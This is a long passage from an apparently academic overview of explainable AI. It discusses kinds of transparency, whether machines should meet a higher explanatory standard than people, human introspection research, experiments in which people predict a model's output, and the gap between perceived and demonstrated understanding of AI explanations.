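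In one tradition, "transparent" means almost the opposite: a tool is transparent when its user stops noticing it and attends only to the task. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, call this transparency-in-use. After a year, the loan officer may glance at a score and think only about the applicant. Andrada and colleagues contrast this with reflective transparency, or seeing into a system. Reflective transparency includes both a system's reasons and its operation, along with other matters such as the energy that training consumes and the effect of satellite navigation on people's ability to find their way. They quote the philosopher Michael Wheeler's observation that a person may understand exactly how a device works while it is broken and unusable, and that a device may be effortless to use even though its workings are impenetrable. The two kinds of transparency can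 also conflict, because a screen that makes the officer stop and study the card's reasons interrupts the fluent use of the card.

### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

When a loan officer refuses an application on judgement alone, the bank accepts a few sentences of reasons, and nobody asks for a record of the officer's brain activity. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that reasons should be enough for machines too. People justify their decisions by giving reasons, even though they are often wrong about the mental processes behind their choices. Zerilli and colleagues see demanding more from machines as a double standard, possibly held because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

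In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli adds the condition that an explanation in terms of reasons should let people predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions. He accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the 2018 argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful whatever psychologists discover about people. If officers and networks turned out to be equally opaque, the bank could demand more transparency from both. A network may also decide on far more applications than any single officer, so its faults would affect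 more applicants. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

The argument is also much weaker for operation than for reasoning. It may be unrealistic to demand a complete, intelligible account of why a network weighed its inputs as it did. But a computer can easily record which version of the system ran, on which data and at what time, so it is realistic to demand that record, even though nobody can keep one of an officer's thoughts.

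### What people can report about their own decisions

The claim that human decisions are opaque draws on a long line of psychological research. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic statement. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all said no.

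In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, the experimenter, Maier, casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they typically thought of using a cord as a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Maier had first shown some people a different hint that he knew was useless. Everyone in this group credited the useless hint and denied that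 the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from such results that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by observing their own thinking. People who had only read descriptions of the experiments named much the same influences as the participants did. An explanation can still be correct if the plausible cause is the real one. In the terms used here, people readily give reasons for their choices but have little access to their own operation.

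Their studies have limits, several of which they point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who credited her mother's detergent may also have been right that it mattered more than the word pair, since students gave the expected answers half as often even without any word pairs.

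More recent work suggests that people have more insight into their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between two homes or two films, which differed on nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 means perfect agreement. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants probably weren't just working out their weights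 from their own behaviour. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got this fully right, compared with about 17% by guessing.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The researchers in the 2025 studies told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes were in front of them. The shoppers had no such instruction and wouldn't have thought of position as a feature of stockings. Similarly, a loan officer might know quite well how much income and missed payments counted, but not know that an applicant's accent had influenced the decision. The reasons people give are therefore a better guide to their deliberate choices than the older experiments suggest, but they offer little protection against bias.

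### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, raises a different objection to the double standard argument. He argues that people may well be wrong about what caused a decision, but that by giving a reason they commit themselves to acting on it. An officer who says she refused an application because of missed payments has told her colleagues what to expect from her. If she ignores missed payments the next day, they will criticise her for inconsistency, so she has a motive to act as she said. Her stated reason may therefore become true of later decisions even if it was false of the first.

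His evidence comes from experiments that others cite for the opposite conclusion. Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But when they chose between the same faces again, they kept picking the one they had defended. In a similar experiment with policy statements, Strandberg and colleagues found that the changed attitudes persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

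Explanation programs such as LIME have no such effect on the models they explain. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a program that attributes those predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will often predict the model's output, but it is false and will stay false until a programmer intervenes. The program could make the explanation true by forcing the model to follow the stated reason. But that would remove the complexity that made the model accurate, and the bank or court might as well use the simpler program on its own.

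This reply concerns future decisions, so it does not help an applicant whom the officer has already refused on other grounds. The experiments are also troubling because the participants were acting in line with preferences that an experimenter had planted. An officer who invents a respectable reason for a biased refusal might apply that reason consistently from then on and still be biased. Peters treats the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly keep to their stated reasons, but an applicant who sees only one decision has no basis for such a complaint. He acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict decisions, and he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than machine decisions.

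The contrast is also less sharp for language models than for the programs Peters discusses. LIME is separate from the model it explains, whereas a language model's reasoning text becomes part of the input it uses to generate its answer. The stated reasons can therefore influence that answer, but they do not commit the model to the same reasons in its next conversation.

### Which kind serves which purpose

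An applicant who wants to contest a refusal usually needs the reason first. If the bank cites two missed payments, she can object that one of them was somebody else's, and the bank can then use its log to find the credit file that contained the error. Walmsley argues that people can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing how the system made it, and tentatively proposes relying on such challenges, for example before a human reviewer, when nobody can explain the system's inner workings. This works well for an applicant whose bank statements prove the error, but less well against a single discriminatory decision, which, as Walmsley notes, an organisation can often defend with some plausible argument.

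Discrimination across many decisions is easier to prove, even without access to the system. Walmsley cites a 2016 analysis by Angwin and colleagues, who found that African Americans were almost twice as likely as white people to get a higher-risk label from COMPAS and then not reoffend. They showed this from scores and outcomes, although the company that owns COMPAS keeps its calculations secret.

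The kind of transparency needed to find a fault depends on where the fault lies. A list of reasons can expose a strange correlation. If LIME listed toe injuries as an important sign of short-sightedness, a doctor would know something was wrong. Google researchers found a fault by generating pictures of the features an image network used to recognise a dumbbell. The pictures included arms, perhaps because every dumbbell in the training data was being lifted by someone. Creel classes this as run transparency, since it revealed something about the training data. Other faults, such as the branch's outdated card or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, won't appear in any list of reasons. Regulators need to see how a system runs for similar purposes. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) quotes a passage on how they may have an organisation demonstrate how it processes personal data, for instance when they suspect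 that an algorithm uses data the organisation has no right to process.

A record of operation is most needed for an agent that acts through tools, such as a language model that can open files and send emails. If the bank's agent reports that it checked an applicant's credit file and refused the loan over two missed payments, an auditor will want to know whether it opened the file, whose file it was, and whether it sent a copy to anyone. The agent's own account can't settle these questions, because it may be wrong about them. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the relevant property traceability. The organisation has to record the evidence while the system runs, since nobody can later compute an explanation from data that wasn't kept. But even a complete log of actions doesn't explain why the agent took them. If the log shows that the agent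 also opened another customer's file, the auditor still has to find out why, and the reasons the agent gave at the time are a useful lead.

The log of a single run is of little use for predicting new cases. An officer who knows that version 6 gave one applicant 6 points doesn't know what it will give the next. A reason helps more, to the extent that it conveys the general rule, though "two missed payments" would mislead the officer about applicants with high incomes. A false reason can also lead to accurate predictions. In Peters's example, someone who believes that the model relies on age will often be right about its outputs, and will go wrong only with people whose age and ethnicity don't fit the usual pattern. Researchers therefore have to include these atypical cases when they test whether an explanation has taught people how a model behaves.

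## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described three levels of evaluation. A bank that wants to know whether an explanation helps people understand its lending network could study loan officers at work (application-grounded), give volunteers a simpler exercise (human-grounded), or have a computer score the explanation without involving people (functionally-grounded).

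### Three levels of evaluation

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the real task. Researchers might give doctors a diagnostic model with explanations and count how many of the model's errors they find, or check whether a system that gives homework hints improves students' marks on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how well explanations written by people help with the same task, as a baseline. This level gives the most direct evidence, but experts are expensive and hard to recruit.

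Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks. Volunteers without special training might choose the better of two explanations, predict what a model will do, or work out how to change its output. Because they cost less than experts such as doctors, researchers can recruit more of them and control the conditions more tightly.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers work without human participants. They compute some property of the explanation or the model, such as the number of inputs it uses, and treat it as a sign of quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property. But Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, put the share of explainable AI papers that test their explanations with people below 1%.

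### How a prediction test works

Most prediction tests belong to the human-grounded level. In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a given input. A typical test of explanations for the bank's network would go like this:

1. Participants study training cases, which are past applications together with the network's decisions.
2. They predict the network's decisions on new applications. Their accuracy is the baseline.
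3. They study the training cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the network's decisions on held-out applications, meaning ones that were not among the training cases.

The simulatability gain is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. Suppose an officer gets 12 of 20 decisions right without explanations and 16 of 20 with them. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, so the gain is 20 points. (Some researchers divide this by the largest gain that was possible, here 40 points, and report 0.5.)

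People learn a good deal from examples alone, so without the baseline the researcher might credit the explanations with all 16 correct answers. The researcher also needs to know how many answers a person could get right by guessing. If the network approved 10 of the 20 applications, guessing gives 50% on average. If it approved 16, an officer who answered "approve" every time would score 80% without having learned anything about individual applicants.

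Twenty answers from one person are also weak evidence, so researchers combine the answers of many participants. Someone who tossed a coin for each application would get 12 or more right about one time in four, so the officer's baseline is barely distinguishable from guessing. Someone would get 16 or more right by tossing coins only about once in 170 attempts.

Participants must predict the model's output, not the correct answer. A loan officer who is sure that an applicant would repay, but expects the network to refuse the loan, should answer "refuse". The instructions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore told participants to predict a robot's answer, regardless of what they believed to be correct.

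In counterfactual simulation, participants see one input with its output and predict the output for a changed input. For example, they see that the network refused an applicant with two missed payments, and predict its decision if there had been only one. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described the reverse task, in which people say what must change to produce a desired output. That version is harder. On the loan card, predicting the effect of one fewer missed payment takes a single addition, whereas getting a refused applicant to 8 points requires choosing which input to change and by how much. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used the harder version, in which participants moved a slider to change one attribute, and found that people did worse at it than at forward simulation.

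### How a test can mislead

An explanation may reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. LIME's list of influential inputs comes with an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who sees a LIME explanation of a test case can copy that estimate. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identified three earlier studies that had used the same cases for explanation and prediction. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine an explanation that encodes only the model's answer, which would let participants score perfectly without learning anything about how the model works. Both teams therefore hid the explanations while participants made forward predictions. In counterfactual tests, an explanation of the original input can stay on the screen because it concerns a different case.

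Participants may also solve the task themselves and ignore the model. One of Hase and Bansal's networks classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 81% accuracy. A reader who classified every review correctly would have predicted about 81% of its outputs while knowing nothing about the network. Hase and Bansal therefore showed participants equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each kind of review, which would reduce that reader's score to 50%.

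This problem is worst when the model rarely errs. In a random sample of 20 applications, a network with 90% accuracy would make about two mistakes. An officer with perfect judgement about borrowers would predict the other 18 decisions correctly without knowing anything about the network, so only the two mistakes could test that knowledge. Including more of the network's mistakes in the test fixes this, but then the score no longer measures how often officers would predict the network correctly on an ordinary day.

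Another remedy is to keep participants from relying on what they already know about the subject. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a model that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, but relabelled the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2".

People may also improve between the two rounds through practice. Colin and colleagues object to designs in which the same participants always work first without explanations and then with them, so they assigned each person to a single condition. They also worried that any picture, even a useless one, might make participants pay closer attention, so they showed one group highlights from a general program for finding eye-catching parts of images, which had nothing to do with the model. If that group had done as well as the groups shown explanations, the benefit could not have come from what the explanations conveyed about the model.

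Memory can also affect the scores. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 training cases, which they couldn't consult during the test. Colin and colleagues let people look back at earlier examples. A loan officer with the card on the desk can also consult it when making a decision, so a test from memory may underestimate how well people would use an explanation at work.

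### Apartment prices and a third bathroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people find simple, visible models easier to predict, and whether this helps them use the models well. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Participants saw either its formula or a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model's rounded prices were also the same for everyone, except for one apartment in the first experiment.

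The two-feature formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000, so it priced an apartment with one bathroom and 540 square feet at $630,000. In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments and then moved on to twelve others. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's price, saw its actual prediction, and estimated what the apartment had sold for.

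People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's prices most accurately, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the pattern recurred in their second experiment. Showing people a model with many parts can evidently make its output harder for them to predict.

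Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had adopted the model's prices.

More worryingly, participants who could see the model's formula corrected an inflated price less than participants who couldn't, even though the formula showed the cause of the error. The price was for a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

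In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that estimating prices beforehand had made them look at the apartment first. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning half the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the formula, but with the warning there was no significant difference.

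In the first two experiments, many black-box participants seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout. This assumption was wrong, but it may have helped them, because their low guesses of the model's price could have pulled down their own estimates. Someone can therefore predict a model less accurately and still make a better decision about the case. The participants were lay people working with a linear model on a few strange apartments, so experienced loan officers might react differently. Still, a bank that shows its officers the card would be wise to flag unusual applicants too.

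### Which explanations help

Hase and Bansal studied explanations of neural networks, whose workings people cannot read directly. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took 39 tests in total and gave 2,166 responses. Besides outputs for the film reviews, they predicted those of a network that used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

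The study compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gave a rule, and inputs that met the rule usually got the same output. A prototype method showed a similar known case, and a decision boundary method showed a series of changes that would flip the output. The fourth kind combined LIME with the other three.

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of outputs on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by almost 10 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 18. No other improvement was statistically significant, and combining four methods had no clear effect.

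Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, breaking down each method's results by type of data and by type of test. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would have seemed significant even if no explanation had any effect, so two positive results are modest evidence. The intervals are also wide, so some of the other methods may help by several points even though the study didn't detect an effect.

For one test item, the explanations did not show participants how changes to a sentence would affect the network's output. The output was positive for a sentence that called a film "bittersweet", but became negative when "teary" replaced that word and two other words changed. Anchor's rule for the original was that "bittersweet" made a positive output likely. The rule no longer applied without that word, so participants had no way to tell what the network would do. LIME gave the altered words such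 small weights that the changes seemed unlikely to matter. Only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct after participants had seen explanations. Similarly, an applicant who learns which facts were enough for a refusal still does not know whether changing them would be enough for approval.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points.

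Colin and colleagues ran larger experiments on image classifiers, with 1,150 participants in total. They compared six attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the model. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The researchers measured usefulness by dividing accuracy after training with explanations by accuracy after training without them. In the invented loan example, this would be 80% divided by 60%, or 1.33.

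The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Wolves and huskies:** like the one Weller describes, this classifier relied on the background. In the last session, people who had trained without explanations predicted 63% of its answers, and people who had trained with a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84%.
- **Leaves:** the classifier separated two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. Accuracy was 79% without explanations and 86% with the best method in the last session.
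- **Foxes:** the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped significantly.

Irrelevant highlights were less useful than real ones. Participants who saw them did slightly worse than people without explanations on the wolves and the foxes, and about the same on the leaves.

Colin and colleagues suggest that highlights failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image affects the model's output, but not which feature of that part matters. A highlight on a patch of snow is almost all a person needs to understand the wolf classifier, but a highlight on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model responds to the ear's length, shape or colour. In support of this explanation, they found that attribution methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. However, they used only three tasks, and other differences between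 the tasks could also explain this pattern.

For tabular data too, the best form of explanation depends on the dataset. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people over 27,600 trials, with one model that graded wine and another that sorted mushrooms. Some participants saw weights, which state how much each attribute counts, and others saw rules in the form of a decision tree. Weights helped most with the wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where they didn't. Participants could follow the rules while they were on the screen but had trouble recalling them afterwards. A bank that replaced its point card with a decision tree might therefore find that officers predicted decisions well when they could see the tree but poorly when they had to remember it.

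### How correct does an explanation have to be?

The attribution methods in these studies differed in many ways at once. One method may be more faithful to the model than another but also produce messier explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by varying only the faithfulness of the explanations, which they call correctness.

To do so they had to know exactly what determined each output, so they invented both the data and the AI. Each item was a wiggly line of 200 points. Most of it was random, but a stretch of 30 points contained an added peak or valley. Lines with an added peak belonged to Class A and lines with an added valley to Class B, and the supposed AI always classified them correctly. Because the random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, people could rarely identify the decisive stretch from the line alone.

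A coloured band, designed to look like the output of an attribution method, marked part of each line as important. For one group it covered the decisive stretch completely, apart from some added noise. For the other groups the researchers shifted it sideways so it overlapped the stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The band stayed visible during the test, but it showed only where to look, so participants still had to notice that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

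The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions and saw the AI's decision after each one. They then made 20 test predictions without feedback, on which guessing would average 50% accuracy. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
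|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Baer and colleagues found no significant drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

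They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. A simpler explanation for the flat part of the curve is that people were already only 4.4 points above guessing at 70% correctness, so a further drop of 10 points would have put them below chance. The experiment shows that a band with 70% overlap was nearly useless in this task, but not whether people would tolerate the same loss of correctness in an easier task, where their accuracy would start further above chance.

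With fully correct explanations, participants fell into two clusters that the averages don't show. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, while many of the others stayed close to guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Poorer explanations thus mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how the AI behaved, rather than lowering everyone's score by a few points. A bank that knew only that its officers averaged 69% might plan a refresher course for all of them, when about half needed no help and the rest had learned almost nothing.

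Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with a perfect explanation. One clue is that 23 participants across the four groups described only the coloured band, not the line beneath it. They may not have realised that the band was there to highlight something.

Participants also rated the explanations on five statements, including whether they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were fully correct, these ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy, between 0.28 and 0.43. When the explanations were less correct, most correlations were close to zero. At 55% correctness, participants predicted barely better than guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood the AI. A questionnaire alone would have missed this illusion of understanding. Within the fully correct group, the ratings were related to accuracy only among people who predicted well, so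 they were least informative about people who predicted poorly.

### Faithfulness scores as a substitute for human tests

Developers usually compare explanation methods by computing a faithfulness score. A common score, based on the deletion test, measures how much the model's confidence falls when the pixels that an explanation marks as most important are removed. Computing such scores costs little and requires no participants, and developers often assume that a method with a higher score will also serve users better.

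Colin and colleagues tested this assumption and found at most a weak relation between faithfulness and usefulness, possibly a negative one. On the wolf and leaf datasets, some of the least useful methods scored among the highest on faithfulness. The methods also differed in complexity and appearance, so the study could not establish whether increasing faithfulness alone would help.

In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants predicted the model's output much better with fully correct explanations than with ones that were 70% correct. But a higher correctness score does not always help users. A developer who raised correctness from 55% to 70% could report a clear improvement even though users would have noticed no benefit, and even at 100% many participants learned little. The percentages in the experiment measure overlap with a known stretch of the line. Scores that come from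 deleting pixels can't be converted into these percentages, and it remains unclear where current methods would fall on this scale.

Tomczyk and colleagues found some evidence that faithful explanations help people predict a model's output. They built a bird classifier that computes the evidence for each part of the bird from that part's pixels alone, and compared its explanations with those of three other methods in a pilot study with 33 people. Participants correctly predicted the classifier's output 51.5% of the time, against 33.3% to 46.5% for the other methods. This is only a hint that faithfulness made the difference, because the study was small and the explanations also differed in appearance.

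Human tests can't replace faithfulness scores either. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks showed that an unfaithful explanation can still help people, so a prediction test could reward it. Developers therefore need a faithfulness test to find out whether an explanation describes the model, and a test with people to find out whether anyone learns from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim still seem right that a score can stand in for human tests once experiments have shown that it tracks their results for the same kind of explanation and task. Nobody has shown this for most current scores.

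### Right predictions from wrong rules

Some people predict well without knowing the rule. Of the 23 participants who did best with fully correct explanations in Baer and colleagues' experiment, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the nine may have had the right idea but struggled to describe the wiggly lines. Others may have learned a shortcut that worked for these items.

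How well a shortcut works depends on the test cases. Suppose the officer who believes that two missed payments always mean refusal is wrong only about applicants who missed two payments but are approved because of their high incomes. If a test of 20 applications includes two such applicants, the officer scores 18, or 90%. If it includes eight, the officer scores 12, or 60%. Researchers can expose a mistaken rule by anticipating likely shortcuts and choosing cases in which each one gives the wrong answer. They can never rule out every shortcut this way, but also asking participants to state the rule makes shortcuts easier to notice.

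A low score is ambiguous too, because people who understand the model can still predict its output badly. At 85% correctness, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern got fewer than 16 predictions right. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter is of limited use when the coloured band is partly in the wrong place, and the random part of the line sometimes obscured the peak or valley. Similarly, an officer might know every point value on the loan card and still make mistakes when adding up scores in a hurry.

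A loan officer who can predict every refusal by the network may still make poor decisions, because the officer also has to judge whether each refusal is right. In the apartment experiments, the formula that helped people predict the model also made them less likely to correct its worst errors. Loan officers may also learn how the network behaves by working with it for years, whereas half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished within about 12 minutes. To find out whether an explanation improves lending, a bank would have to give it to some officers and not to others, then compare how many good applicants each group turned away and how many bad loans it approved.

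## Feeling that one understands and showing it

A trial that compares officers' loans would take a bank a long time because loans go bad slowly, while a questionnaire would take an afternoon. The questionnaire would measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say or feel they understand a system. This can differ from demonstrated understanding, which is what they show on a task that researchers can score.

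### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, wrote a questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has seven statements, which people rate on a five-point scale of agreement after working with a system and its explanations. They include:

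- "From the explanation, I know how the [tool] works."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works tells me how to use it."

A loan officer could agree strongly with all three and still have no idea what the network will do with the next application.

To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers judge whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, but the raters accepted the rest. Average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0.50 is usually the minimum acceptable value. The statements also measured much the same thing, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (the maximum is 1).

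Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The bad ones were sparse and contained some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance with so few people. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid. That conclusion seems too strong, because neither the experts' review nor the volunteers' ratings were compared with what anyone had understood. The experts mostly agreed that the statements were relevant, and people could probably tell good explanations from bad ones. *Measures for explainable AI* concedes that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

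*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes another questionnaire, whose scores correlate with measures of how people and software agents perform together. The field still has no agreed standard. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly list standardised metrics among the field's needs.

The phrase "how it works" is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, an officer who agrees that she knows how the network works may mean that she knows which boxes to fill in.

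### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their understanding even of things they use every day. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
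3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

The second ratings were lower. The first had averaged only around the middle of the scale, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*, but even that was too high. People overestimated themselves less on film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people know at once whether they can name a capital, but are much less sure what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain.

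The second rating may not be accurate either. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that trying to explain one thing made people report knowing less about unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, they rated their understanding of how snow forms lower. Part of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence.

### The same test with AI explanations

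*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to an imaginary platform on which private individuals lend to strangers. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. The model combined 100 decision trees, too many for a person to follow. SHAP, the attribution method, determined the colour of each cell, which was red if that fact about the borrower raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents subtracted 7 percentage points from the starting value of 32%. Participants could also invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

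Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and another 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how much each value counted and how the features interacted.

| Stage just completed | Mean rating, with moderator | Mean rating, online |
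|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model behaves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. On average, the two groups answered 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, slightly more than the 1.86 expected from guessing. Recordings of six people who thought aloud suggest an explanation. Some built rules from a few striking cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and missed that another feature also mattered.

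Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group. Answering the questions didn't lower ratings significantly in either group, although people got most of them wrong. Their ratings fell once they saw their results. A bank that tested its officers without telling them their scores might leave them as confident as before.

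The study doesn't establish that SHAP caused the overconfidence. The online group already rated itself 4.33 with no explanations, and nobody took the prediction test at that point, so some of the later rise in ratings may have been justified. The last ratings may also be too low, because online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they had answered five of the eight questions correctly, well above chance.

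### Preferred explanations and better decisions

Users can also say which of two explanations they prefer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people make better decisions with the explanations they prefer. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained some answers by showing four similar meals and others by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

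In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer while seeing its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decisions people would make with the system. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice and both kinds of explanation.

Among people predicting the AI's answers, 62% preferred the similar meals, while 63% of those making their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, people making their own decisions gave the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either. The difference did not show up in ratings of understanding, which did not differ between the two kinds of explanation, or in the prediction test, where people scored 64% with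 either kind. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

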